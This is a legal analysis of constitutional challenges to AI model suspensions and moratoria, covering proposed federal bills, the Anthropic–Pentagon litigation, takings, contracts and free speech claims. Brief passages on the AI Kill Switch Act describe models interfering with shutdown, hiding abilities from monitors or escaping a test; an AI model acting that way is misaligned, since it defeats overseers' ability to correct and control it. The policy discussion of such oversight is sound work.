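The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must be helping someone with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". The bill doesn't specify how soon the harm has to be likely, so a developer would argue that it means within days, and the government would argue that it means within months.

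The secretary can stop a model entirely or only for particular users, purposes or channels. An order could, for example, cut off anonymous accounts but leave hospitals connected. It can also cover training and internal use.

But the act doesn't cover enough models. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives its threshold as more than 10^26 training operations, and the bill lets officials raise that number but not lower it. According to Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below the threshold. The secretary couldn't use section 8 against any of those models, however dangerous it turned out to be.

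Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it harder to send another letter like the one Anthropic received in June, though an official could cite a different reason, such as foreign military use. The rule conflicts with the AI Kill Switch Act, which doesn't mention section 8. If Congress passed both bills, a developer could argue that Homeland Security had no power to shut down a model for remaining dangerous after an incident.

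Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a covered incident occurs if a model interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction, hides its abilities from a monitor, or pursues a goal that nobody intended. Unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage also counts. The secretary therefore can't act on an alarming test result alone.

The definition also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. OpenAI could have cited that exclusion after the Hugging Face incident, which began during a test. The government would have answered that the break-in took place outside the test. A drafter could settle the point by adding that an escape from a test counts as an incident.

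### A model suspended overnight

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking away liberty or property without due process of law. Courts usually use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much process is due. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability payments after a review on paper and offered him a full hearing only afterwards. The Supreme Court allowed this after weighing Eldridge's interest in the payments, the risk of a mistake and how much an earlier hearing would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of extra hearings.

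Suppose government testers discover at 6 p.m. that a model gives usable instructions for making a virus spread more easily. The Secretary of Commerce orders the developer to withdraw the model by midnight. It earns $4 million a day.

A 45-day suspension would cost the developer $180 million in sales. It probably couldn't recover that money from the government, even if the order was a mistake.

The order may well rest on a mistake. The testers may have used a version without the filters that customers get, or the instructions may already be in a textbook. The developer's engineers might spot either problem within an hour if they saw the test logs. A two-week hearing with witnesses would catch more errors, but it would come too late if the danger was real.

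If the test is right, the government has an overwhelming interest in speed, since any user could copy the instructions that night. But a phone call to the developer at 7 p.m. would hardly delay the order. A court would probably excuse the secretary from holding a hearing first, but it might still object if nobody had called the developer. The answer would change if the agency had had the results for three weeks, because it could then have sent the developer the logs and waited for a written reply.

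A hearing has to follow soon in either case. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after his horse failed a drug test. The Supreme Court held that the test justified suspending him before a hearing, but that the state should have guaranteed him a prompt one afterwards. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court accepted that a bank president suspended by regulators after his indictment might wait 90 days. A developer could argue for a faster hearing, because a grand jury had already found reason to charge the bank president, and a test by the secretary's own staff is a weaker check.

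The FRONTIER Act probably meets this standard. A developer that asked for a hearing the day after receiving the order would get a ruling by day 31. The secretary would have to disclose the evidence behind the order and prove that it was adequate.

Getting into court is harder, because no court could review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one. If the secretary let the order lapse after 45 days, a court might never review it. The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8 itself, or the secretary's authority under the act, is unconstitutional. But the exception wouldn't cover a developer's claim that the secretary acted out of spite, because that claim challenges the order rather than the section. The drafter should extend the exception to any constitutional claim against an order.

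The AI Kill Switch Act gives a developer much less protection than the FRONTIER Act. The developer has 48 hours to petition the department that issued the order, has no stated right to see the evidence, and loses the petition if the department doesn't reply. It can then go to the appeals court, but the shutdown continues unless the judges suspend it. This is probably too little process for an order with no end date. Copying the FRONTIER Act's hearing and time limits would fix most of this without delaying the first order.

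### Laws and orders aimed at one company

Congress could also name a company in a statute, but the Constitution forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish an identifiable party without a trial. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a law that cut off the salaries of three named government employees whom members of Congress had accused of subversion.

Companies have also used the ban on bills of attainder. After a leak shut down a New York nuclear plant in 2000, the state legislature barred its owner, Consolidated Edison, from charging customers for the replacement power. A federal appeals court held in 2002 that the law was a bill of attainder.

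But a law can burden one company without punishing it. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a ban on federal use of software from Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, because Congress was protecting government computers from a future threat. In 2024 the same court rejected TikTok's claim that a law unconstitutionally punished it. Under these cases, a statute that suspended one AI model by name until it passed a safety test would have a fair chance of being upheld, but one that barred the model's maker from the industry because of a past accident would look more like New York's law.

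The rule against bills of attainder restricts legislatures, not officials, so a developer suspended by an official would instead have to claim unequal treatment, like the homeowner in *Olech*. The Supreme Court narrowed such claims in *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), holding that public employees can't bring them. The Court gave the example of a police officer who can stop only some of the drivers who are speeding. The officer may pick any of them unless the reason is a forbidden one, such as race.

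An official who suspended one of two equally dangerous models would use the same argument. That argument would be less persuasive if the statute relied on published test scores, because the official would then have to explain why they suspended only one of two models with the same score.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Retaliation for speech is another forbidden reason, and Anthropic accused the Pentagon of it in 2026. The case is the closest courts have come to reviewing a suspension order, because officials acted against a single developer on the ground that its models were dangerous. Anthropic could still train models and sell them to the public, however.

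The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025, it asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law didn't account for what AI makes possible.

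On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement two days later.

On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, a 2010 law covering sensitive defense systems and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under the 2018 act go to the D.C. Circuit (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*), so Anthropic sued both there and in a federal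 trial court in California on the same day.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on August 27 in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. In it, the Pentagon warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it had no access to a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government stopped defending that claim and argued instead that it could no longer trust the company.

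To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

Lin found that Amodei's statements were protected even though they concerned a contract. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and the memorandum criticized the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Government lawyers said the refusal to change the contract would have been reason enough by itself. But the Pentagon had accepted the same two limits for two years while giving Anthropic high security clearances. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the official who wrote the memorandum emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very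 close here."

Lin also found a due process violation under the *Mathews* test. The designation damaged Anthropic's reputation and ended its right to compete for federal work. A chance to reply would have let Anthropic correct the Pentagon's mistake about the Pentagon's own access to Claude, and nothing was urgent enough to justify skipping that step. Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the government had listed as a Chinese military company. Under that decision, the government must give such a company notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer in writing, unless it can show a particular need for urgency.

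The designation also failed under the 2010 statute, which Lin read as applying to covert sabotage, not open disagreement over a contract. Hegseth hadn't explained why milder measures wouldn't work, and the government conceded that he had no authority to ban contractors from other dealings with Anthropic. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic to Anthropic from the start, refusing in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company mattered less than keeping courts out of military purchasing during a conflict. After Lin's decision, the government told the appeals court that the two designations were distinct actions, as MLex's *US government says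 Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had stayed within the limits of the act and the Constitution, and that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of his job. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the act's definition of a supply chain risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

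### Deference and abuse

The wording of the two statutes may explain part of the disagreement. The 2010 statute concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a system, and that broader wording fits an American supplier more easily. But the courts also differed in how much they trusted Hegseth, since Lin compared the Pentagon's stated fears with its conduct, while the D.C. Circuit majority largely left the judgment about risk to him.

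The D.C. Circuit's approach matters more to a developer facing a future suspension, because both House bills send challenges to courts in Washington, where that circuit's decisions are binding. The developer couldn't sue in California. The developer's best answer to Katsas would be that Hegseth was choosing suppliers for the armed forces, whereas a suspension order can stop a company from selling to anyone. Courts generally give the government more freedom as a customer than as a regulator.

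Lin's findings show how an official could misuse a suspension power. Congress passed the 2010 statute to deal mainly with foreign saboteurs, and she found that Hegseth had used it to punish a critic. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would eventually need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk with a factual basis, which is harder to invent than a loss of trust. But a court that defers heavily on questions of risk may not ask whether the finding was the real reason for the suspension.

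The AI Kill Switch Act would make retaliation harder to prove because it sends developers straight to an appeals court, which doesn't normally take testimony. Lin relied partly on emails and sworn statements from outside the Pentagon's official record. A drafter should let a trial court hear a retaliation claim within days, whether the order is provisional or final.

An independent check within the suspension process would also help. The FRONTIER Act already requires the outside auditors of the largest developers to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours. Congress could let the secretary act alone to suspend a model for up to a week, and require approval from a panel of independent technical experts for anything longer. The secretary could still act overnight, but would find it harder to prolong a suspension out of a grudge.

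## Answering claims for lost property and broken contracts

A pause that is lawful and well supported can still cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars, and the developer may argue that the public should bear that cost. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which also binds states and counties, requires a government that takes private property for public use to pay "just compensation".

### Three tests for a taking

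A court first asks whether the government physically took the property. If officials seize it or let other people occupy it, the government nearly always has to pay, however good its reasons. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a California regulation that let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year.

If nobody seized or entered the property, the court asks whether a regulation left it with no economic use; a 95 percent loss isn't enough. David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina, and two years later a new state law stopped him from building on them. The trial court found the lots worthless and awarded him more than $1.2 million. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a total loss like this requires compensation unless older rules of property or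 nuisance law already barred the use.

Most claims fail both tests and go to a balancing test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). According to the law firm Farrell Fritz, a court weighs the economic effect on the owner, the interference with reasonable investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action. In *Penn Central*, the owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 stories on top of it, and the city refused because the station was a landmark. The Supreme Court found no taking, since the owner could still run the station at a reasonable return. The planning newsletter CP&DR exaggerates only slightly when it says this test "virtually always favors government interests".

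### Thirty-two months at Lake Tahoe

*Tahoe-Sierra* decided which test applies to a temporary stop. The plaintiffs included about 400 people who had bought vacant lots, mostly to build retirement or vacation homes. Many of them could build nothing for 32 months. The trial judge thought they would lose under *Penn Central* but win under *Lucas*, because the agency had temporarily deprived them of all economically viable use of their land. An appeals court reversed that ruling, and the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the agency, six to three.

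The owners wanted the Court to treat the 32 months as a separate piece of property that the agency had taken entirely. Justice John Paul Stevens called this reasoning circular. If courts divided ownership into periods that matched each restriction, every delay would count as a total loss, even the ordinary wait for a building permit. He wrote that a court must consider the whole parcel, in time as well as in area. A temporary ban could not make a lot worthless, because the lot would recover its value once the ban ended.

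Stevens also worried that if every delay required payment, planners would rush their work or give up moratoria altogether. Without moratoria, he feared, owners would hurry to build before a plan could stop them.

Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting with two colleagues, counted the moratorium as almost six years long instead of 32 months, because he included the period when a federal injunction blocked the agency's 1984 plan for violating the agency's own environmental standards. He also thought the label "temporary" meant little, since the supposedly permanent ban in *Lucas* had lasted less than two years. If the agency had leased the lots for six years to keep them empty, it would have had to pay rent. Rehnquist (2002) argued in *Supreme Court Dissenting Opinion III* that ordinary permit delays were different because property owners have always held their land subject to them.

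Justice Clarence Thomas wrote a short separate dissent. He called the promise that the land would regain its value "cold comfort" and quoted the economist John Maynard Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead.

Owners can cite Stevens's concession in the majority opinion that courts should perhaps view a moratorium of more than one year with "special skepticism". The Tahoe moratorium survived because the trial judge had found that the agency reasonably needed 32 months to write its plan. Charlotte, North Carolina, may have to make a similar showing. It paused new data centers in June 2026 and in October extended the pause to as late as October 18, 2027, according to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). That could bring the total to 16 months.

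A government that loses a takings case can't escape payment by repealing its moratorium. In 1978 a flood destroyed a church's campground in a canyon near Los Angeles, and the county then banned rebuilding there. In *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987), the Supreme Court held that if a regulation takes all use of a property, the government owes compensation for the time the regulation was in force. But the Court didn't decide whether the county's ban was a taking, and the California courts later held that it wasn't.

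Even the possibility of such a bill may frighten a small government. Hill County repealed its pause soon after facing a claim that K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026) describes as takings-based.

### What a developer owns

A developer has to identify its property before it can claim that the government took it. It may own the drives that hold a model's weights, and it can claim the weights themselves as a trade secret unless it has published them. A copyright claim is weaker because a training process sets the weights, rather than a human author.

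*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) is the main precedent on trade secrets. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health and safety data that it gave the Environmental Protection Agency to get its pesticides approved. Congress later let the agency use such data when it considered rivals' products, and disclose some of it to the public. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property if state law treats them as property, and that their value lies in keeping others from learning or using them.

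Monsanto still won only in part. Between 1972 and 1978, federal law guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as a trade secret, so Monsanto could reasonably rely on that guarantee. It had no such guarantee for data it submitted earlier, and when it submitted data later, it knew that the agency might use or disclose them.

A developer would have more trouble claiming a property right to release its model. In 1999 the Supreme Court distinguished a business's assets, which are property, from the activity of doing business or making a profit, which ordinarily is not. Mark and Scher consider the due process risk of an approval system for AI models negligible, but they advise regulators to define what "entitlement" a laboratory has to develop a model and when it begins. A statute could provide, for example, that training a model creates no right to deploy it. Such a provision wouldn't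 cancel property that developers already had, but it would weaken any later developer's claim that it had expected to sell freely.

### Stopping use, taking weights and destroying them

Under a deployment ban, the developer keeps the weights, which stay secret, and may still be able to use the model internally. A court would therefore normally apply the *Penn Central* balancing test. Even if the model lost all its value, *Lucas* might not apply, because the Court wrote in that case that owners of personal property should expect that new rules may make it worthless, at least if they can profit from it only by selling it. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Court upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers, including those acquired legally before the ban.

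An order to surrender weights is much riskier for the government. A Depression-era price-support program required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47 percent in one year. When Marvin and Laura Horne refused, officials fined them more than $680,000. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government must pay when it physically takes personal property, just as it must for land.

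The government might ask for a copy of the weights instead, as the Energy Department could under S. 2938. A copy differs from the raisins in *Horne* because the developer still has the original. Government lawyers would also cite *Monsanto* and argue that a developer accepts the condition by applying to deploy a model. The developer would cite *Horne*, in which Chief Justice Roberts distinguished *Monsanto* by writing that raisins "are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack". The Court refused to treat selling raisins as a special privilege that farmers could get only by giving up part of their crop.

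A frontier model that can help someone make a weapon is closer to the pesticide. The drafter can still reduce the risk by requiring officials to test the model on the developer's own computers. If officials must take a copy, the statute should forbid them to share it with the developer's rivals and require them to delete it after the test.

Older cases give some support to an order to destroy model weights. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia order landowners to cut down red cedars that carried an apple tree disease, without paying for the trees' value. In 2021 a federal appeals court denied compensation to people whom the Justice Department had ordered to destroy or surrender their bump stocks, which make rifles fire faster, because a ban on machine guns already limited the owners' rights to them. But three years later the Supreme Court held that bump stocks weren't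 machine guns under that ban, so the 2021 ruling is now less useful to a government.

Destroying a model also doesn't suit a moratorium, because the developer can't resume work on it afterward. If the government fears theft, it can require the developer to keep the weights encrypted and offline until the pause ends.

### A billion-dollar model and a nine-month pause

In August 2026 commissioners in Durham County, North Carolina, adopted a nine-month moratorium on large data centers. WHQR's *Durham County approves a nine-month moratorium on large data centers* (2026) quotes Commissioner Nida Allam as saying that a delay of that length costs a company money, while harm to residents' health lasts a lifetime. Her description of the delay suits a building site, which will still be there when the pause ends in May 2027, but a frontier model may be nearly obsolete by then.

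Suppose a developer spends $1 billion to train a model. It expects to earn $2 billion from the model after running costs: $150 million a month for 12 months, then another $200 million in total once newer models have drawn most customers away. The day before release, the government imposes a nine-month pause.

If rivals keep improving during the pause, the model has only three good months left. It earns $450 million in those months and $200 million afterwards, for a total of $650 million. The pause costs the developer $1.35 billion and turns a $1 billion profit into a $350 million loss. Whether a court finds a taking will depend heavily on what it compares that $1.35 billion with.

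| What the court counts as the property | Value without the pause | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| The model during the nine months | $1.35 billion | 100% |
| The model over its whole life | $2 billion | 67.5% |
| The whole company, if it is worth $100 billion | $100 billion | 1.35% |

*Tahoe-Sierra* bars the court from considering only the nine months, as the developer would like. The government would like it to consider the whole company. In *Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017), a case about two neighboring lots with the same owners, the Supreme Court asked whether a reasonable owner would expect the law to treat the lots as one property. The developer could argue that it trained, named and priced the model separately. The government could answer that customers subscribe to a service and keep paying for older models during the pause, which would also reduce the developer's loss.

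Even a 67.5 percent loss wouldn't guarantee compensation. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking near homes, although the brickyard's owner said it cut the value of his land by 92.5 percent, from about $800,000 to $60,000.

But land cases may mislead a court about an asset that ages this fast. The trial judge in *Tahoe-Sierra* heard that owners waited an average of 25 years between buying a lot and building on it. The 32-month moratorium took up about 11 percent of that time, while the nine-month pause takes up 75 percent of the model's best year. Although Stevens's assurance that property recovers its value when the ban ends is true of a vacant lot, it may be badly wrong about a model.

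*Yancey v. United States* (1990) is a better comparison for the developer. During an outbreak of bird flu, a federal quarantine stopped Virginia turkey breeders from shipping eggs out of the area. Their flock was healthy, but with no market for the eggs they sold the birds for slaughter and lost about 77 percent of the flock's value. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in most claims for money against the United States, upheld an award of compensation under *Penn Central*. A developer whose safe model lost most of its value in a pause would make the same argument. The government would reply by trying to show that the developer's model, unlike the breeders' birds, was itself dangerous.

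The developer's loss also depends on whether the moratorium covers its rivals. A blanket pause stops them too, so the model may still be among the best when the pause ends. If it then earned the full $2 billion nine months late, the delay would cost about $140 million at a discount rate of 10 percent a year. Competition from foreign models could make the loss much larger. If officials suspended only this developer, or gave relief to its main rival, the loss could come close to $1.35 billion.

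The developer would probably lose a claim over a blanket nine-month pause, especially if it began training after Congress had started to debate one. It would have a much better claim if an official suspended its model alone and the danger turned out not to exist. The statute could set aside money for that mistake, for instance to repay training costs that the developer can no longer recover.

### The eviction moratorium cases

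Landlords did better than most takings plaintiffs after the pandemic because they could claim a physical taking. In *Heights Apartments v. Walz* (2022), a landlord challenged orders by Minnesota's governor that barred most evictions. A federal appeals court let the landlord's claims proceed, including a claim that the state had physically taken its property by forcing it to house tenants it could otherwise have removed. The court relied on the Supreme Court's ruling about union organizers' access to farms.

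Landlords who sued over the CDC's national moratorium won a similar ruling in *Darby Development Co. v. United States* (2024). The government argued that the CDC had never had the authority to stop evictions, so its order couldn't count as a taking by the United States. The Federal Circuit disagreed, two to one, and let the landlords pursue compensation. If an agency pauses AI under a doubtful statute, it could therefore still face compensation claims in another court after one court strikes down the pause.

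Other courts have rejected the landlords' theory. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against apartment owners in Los Angeles, reasoning that the owners had invited the tenants in. The Supreme Court declined to hear the owners' appeal in 2025, with two justices dissenting.

None of these rulings helps an AI developer much, because a deployment ban doesn't force the developer to let anyone use its property. The theory would fit better if an official ordered a company to keep running a model for particular customers without pay, or to give outside researchers free use of its computers.

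### Claims over broken contracts

The Contracts Clause doesn't bind Congress because it appears in a list of things no state may do. A company whose contracts fail because of a federal moratorium can still bring a due process claim, but Congress needs only a rational reason for the law.

Congress has to keep the government's own contracts. Two oil companies had paid the United States $156 million for leases off North Carolina. In 1990, Congress passed a law that delayed approval of drilling there by at least 13 months. In *Mobil Oil Exploration v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts and had to return the money. A drafter should therefore check whether the moratorium would withdraw any permission or access that a federal contract promises a developer.

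The current test for the states comes from *Sveen v. Melin* (2018). Mark Sveen had named his wife, Kaye Melin, as the beneficiary of his life insurance. Minnesota later passed a law that automatically cancels such a choice when a couple divorces. The couple divorced, Sveen died without changing the policy, and his children claimed the money.

The Court first asks whether the law substantially impairs a contract. It considers how far the law undermines the bargain, whether it upsets reasonable expectations, and whether the parties can protect themselves. If it does, the Court asks whether the law is an appropriate and reasonable way to advance a significant and legitimate public purpose. The Court upheld Minnesota's law at the first step because Sveen could have kept Melin as his beneficiary by sending the insurer a form.

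Suppose a developer has promised a hospital chain a new model by March 1 for $40 million, and in February the state bans deployment for a year. The developer can't escape the ban by filing a form, so a court might well find that the ban substantially impairs the contract. The state would then have to show that the ban is reasonable, and judges usually give legislatures considerable leeway on that question unless the state is escaping its own debts. The Court upheld a longer delay in *Blaisdell*, which helps the state, though the lenders in that case received rent.

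The state can still lose at the second step. In *Heights Apartments*, the appeals court found that the landlord had plausibly alleged that the governor's orders went further than the pandemic justified. If an AI developer won on this ground, a court could stop the state from enforcing the moratorium against the developer's contract, whereas a successful takings claim normally leads only to payment.

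The developer's chip rental may be a bigger problem than its contract with the hospital. Contract law often excuses a seller when a government order makes delivery illegal, so the developer probably wouldn't owe the hospital damages. But the ban doesn't make it illegal to pay for rented chips, so the developer would still owe rent. If a legislature suspended those payments, the chips' owner would bear the loss and could then bring its own Contracts Clause claim.

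### Projects already begun

Developers have the strongest claim to finish a project if state law gives them a vested right, meaning a right to complete it under the old rules. In many states, a builder gains this right by spending substantial money in good faith reliance on a valid permit. Two data center rulings in autumn 2026 show how much the paperwork can matter.

ECO TIP West planned a 750-megawatt data center on industrial land in Chatham County, North Carolina. According to ECO TIP West LLC's *Complaint* (2026), the company needed the county to confirm the zoning in writing by 5:30 p.m. one day in October 2025, or it would lose its place in the electric utility's queue. The county replied that day that a data center needed a special permit unless the site had public water and sewer. The next day, after the water company confirmed the supply, the county wrote that the project was allowed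 "by right".

In February 2026 the county imposed a 12-month moratorium, which it said would give staff time to study data centers and write modern standards (Chatham County). ECO TIP, which says it had already spent more than $11 million, asked for an exemption. North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026) reports the company's allegation that officials refused without any detailed analysis. The company sued in April, arguing that the county had skipped required steps and that state law exempted the project even if the moratorium was valid.

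Beck (2026) reports that a state judge rejected the moratorium in September. ECO TIP's two arguments would affect the county very differently. If a moratorium is invalid, every developer can proceed, but if one project is exempt, the pause can continue for the rest. A clear exemption for projects with prior approvals therefore protects the moratorium as well as the developers, because a judge can then rule for one plaintiff without striking down the whole measure.

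In Nashville, DC BLOX had spent roughly $23 million on two parcels near the city's zoo before the city paused zoning, grading and building permits for data centers. In October, federal judge Eli Richardson dismissed all nine of the company's claims. He said he couldn't evaluate the constitutional claims because the company hadn't made clear what property interest was at stake (NewsChannel 5, *Federal judge dismisses DC BLOX's lawsuit over proposed Nashville data center*). *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* (Monterose, 2026) reports that the suit was inconsistent on that point.

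DC BLOX owned the land, but that didn't by itself give it a right to a permit to build a data center there. Richardson also rejected a comparison with a rival data center developer, because the moratorium didn't cover trade permits. He wrote that DC BLOX may have felt "sandbagged", but that this alone didn't give it a federal case. He left five disputes over Tennessee law to the state courts and gave the company 21 days to rewrite three of its claims.

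Even a developer with a good claim may have to wait for a remedy. In November a Missouri judge refused to block Springfield's moratorium during a lawsuit because the developer hadn't shown irreparable harm, as KSMU's *Injunction denied in Springfield data center moratorium case* (2026) reports. Courts often regard lost money as harm that a later payment can repair. But in October companies linked to the same developer had won an injunction against a moratorium in Benton County.

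An AI developer's position would be closer to DC BLOX's than to ECO TIP's. It generally doesn't need a permit to train a model, so even after spending $1 billion it may have no official document to base a vested right on. It could ask the legislature to exempt models already in training, but that might cover the models that prompted the moratorium. A narrower rule would let the developer finish and store a model that was already in training when the bill was introduced, but not deploy it until the pause ended or the model qualified for relief.

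## Answering the claim that AI models are speech

A developer that wins a takings claim usually gets money while the moratorium continues. A free speech claim is more dangerous to the government, because a court that accepts it can block the moratorium. The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether the First Amendment protects an AI model or the text it generates, so both sides have to argue from cases about encryption software, social media feeds and burned draft cards.

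The argument depends on which activity the moratorium forbids. A moratorium might bar companies from training a model, using it internally, selling access to it, or publishing its weights for anyone to download.

### Code as speech

In the 1990s, U.S. export controls required a license to publish strong encryption software online. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code (the version people can read) of an encryption program called Snuffle. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held two to one that the license requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place.

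Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code but added that judges must consider what the code does when a computer runs it.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios won an order against a hacker magazine that had posted a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. The appeals court accepted that the program was speech but upheld the order because it concerned the program's ability to unlock DVDs, not any idea the program expressed. Mark and Scher find similar results in later cases about software for simulating nuclear reactions and making untraceable guns. A developer can use these precedents to get a speech claim into court, but the government has usually won.

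### Four activities, four claims

Training looks least like speech, since it mostly consists of running chips for months. A developer would answer that its engineers make expressive choices throughout. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) against Colorado describes how engineers choose the subjects and sources a model learns from. *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem*, from the free speech advocacy group FIRE, makes the same argument about fine-tuning and the standing instructions developers give their models. An editor makes similar choices when compiling an anthology, and the Supreme Court wrote in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that creating information is speech.

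The best reply is that a compute limit restricts none of those choices. The developer could still pick any text, write any training algorithm and publish it. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York officials sought to close an adult bookstore for a year because of prostitution on the premises. The Supreme Court rejected the owners' First Amendment defense because the closure law had nothing to do with books.

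But New York's law applied to buildings of every kind, while a compute threshold affects only AI developers. They could cite *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Court struck down a tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. Because of an exemption, only a few of the largest newspapers paid it, and the state had no adequate reason for singling them out. Developers would argue that they need computation as newspapers need paper and ink. The government would have to show that danger rises with training compute, which is harder now that Anthropic has said some of its frontier models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

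A ban on internal use raises a different problem, because employees who question a model and read its answers are receiving information, and they have a right to do so even without a public audience. Mark and Scher also expect the First Amendment to protect AI research in universities and probably in companies.

The government would reply that it isn't trying to stop employees from reading. The sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act worry about models that build their successors. Code that a model writes and runs itself may never reach a human reader. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), a company sold software that gave signals to buy or sell currency futures, and told customers to follow them without second-guessing. An appeals court held that the signals weren't protected speech in that form, because the customer merely passed an instruction from the software to the market. A drafter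 can use this distinction by barring companies from letting a covered model train or modify other models, while leaving employees free to ask it questions.

A developer's speech claim is strongest when it sells access to a model, because customers mostly get text. Books are sold too, and that doesn't reduce their protection. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* describes two people who needed liver transplants after an encyclopedia of mushrooms misled them. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), an appeals court refused to let them sue the publisher as if the book were a defective product, because such suits would deter authors from writing about useful subjects. A model that answers a question about mushrooms serves much the same purpose as the encyclopedia.

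The best reply comes from the same opinion, in which the court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts. Other courts had treated the charts as products because pilots use them like a compass, and this court suggested that software might also be a product. An AI agent that operates a customer's computers is more like a chart than a book. FIRE accepts that some of what AI systems do, such as taking actions in the world, may not raise the same First Amendment issues as giving information.

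Publishing weights most resembles what Bernstein did. The developer gives information to anyone who wants it, and researchers study published weights to learn how models work. But hardly anyone reads the numbers directly. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in a 2024 essay that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights, because they instruct a computer and don't carry a message between people. Mark and Scher agree and compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. They read *Bernstein* as denying protection to object code, but the panel left that question open.

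The word "general" matters because a court would almost certainly strike down a ban on the weights of models that criticized the president, even if no one could read the weights.

### What courts have decided about output

The Supreme Court came closest to this question in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the 2024 case about Florida's and Texas's social media laws. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts under its own content standards, even if an algorithm applies them. The Court did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to users' behavior. Justice Barrett, concurring, asked whether anyone has made an expressive choice if a company simply lets an AI model decide which posts are hateful.

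A lower court has since relied on that gap to rule against the platforms. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* reports that in August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block a California law that restricts personalized feeds for minors. He thought the feeds mirrored users' own interests. The government could make the same argument about a chatbot, whose answers depend on what the user asks. But developers train chatbots to follow written standards about what to say, so their answers reflect more than the user's interests.

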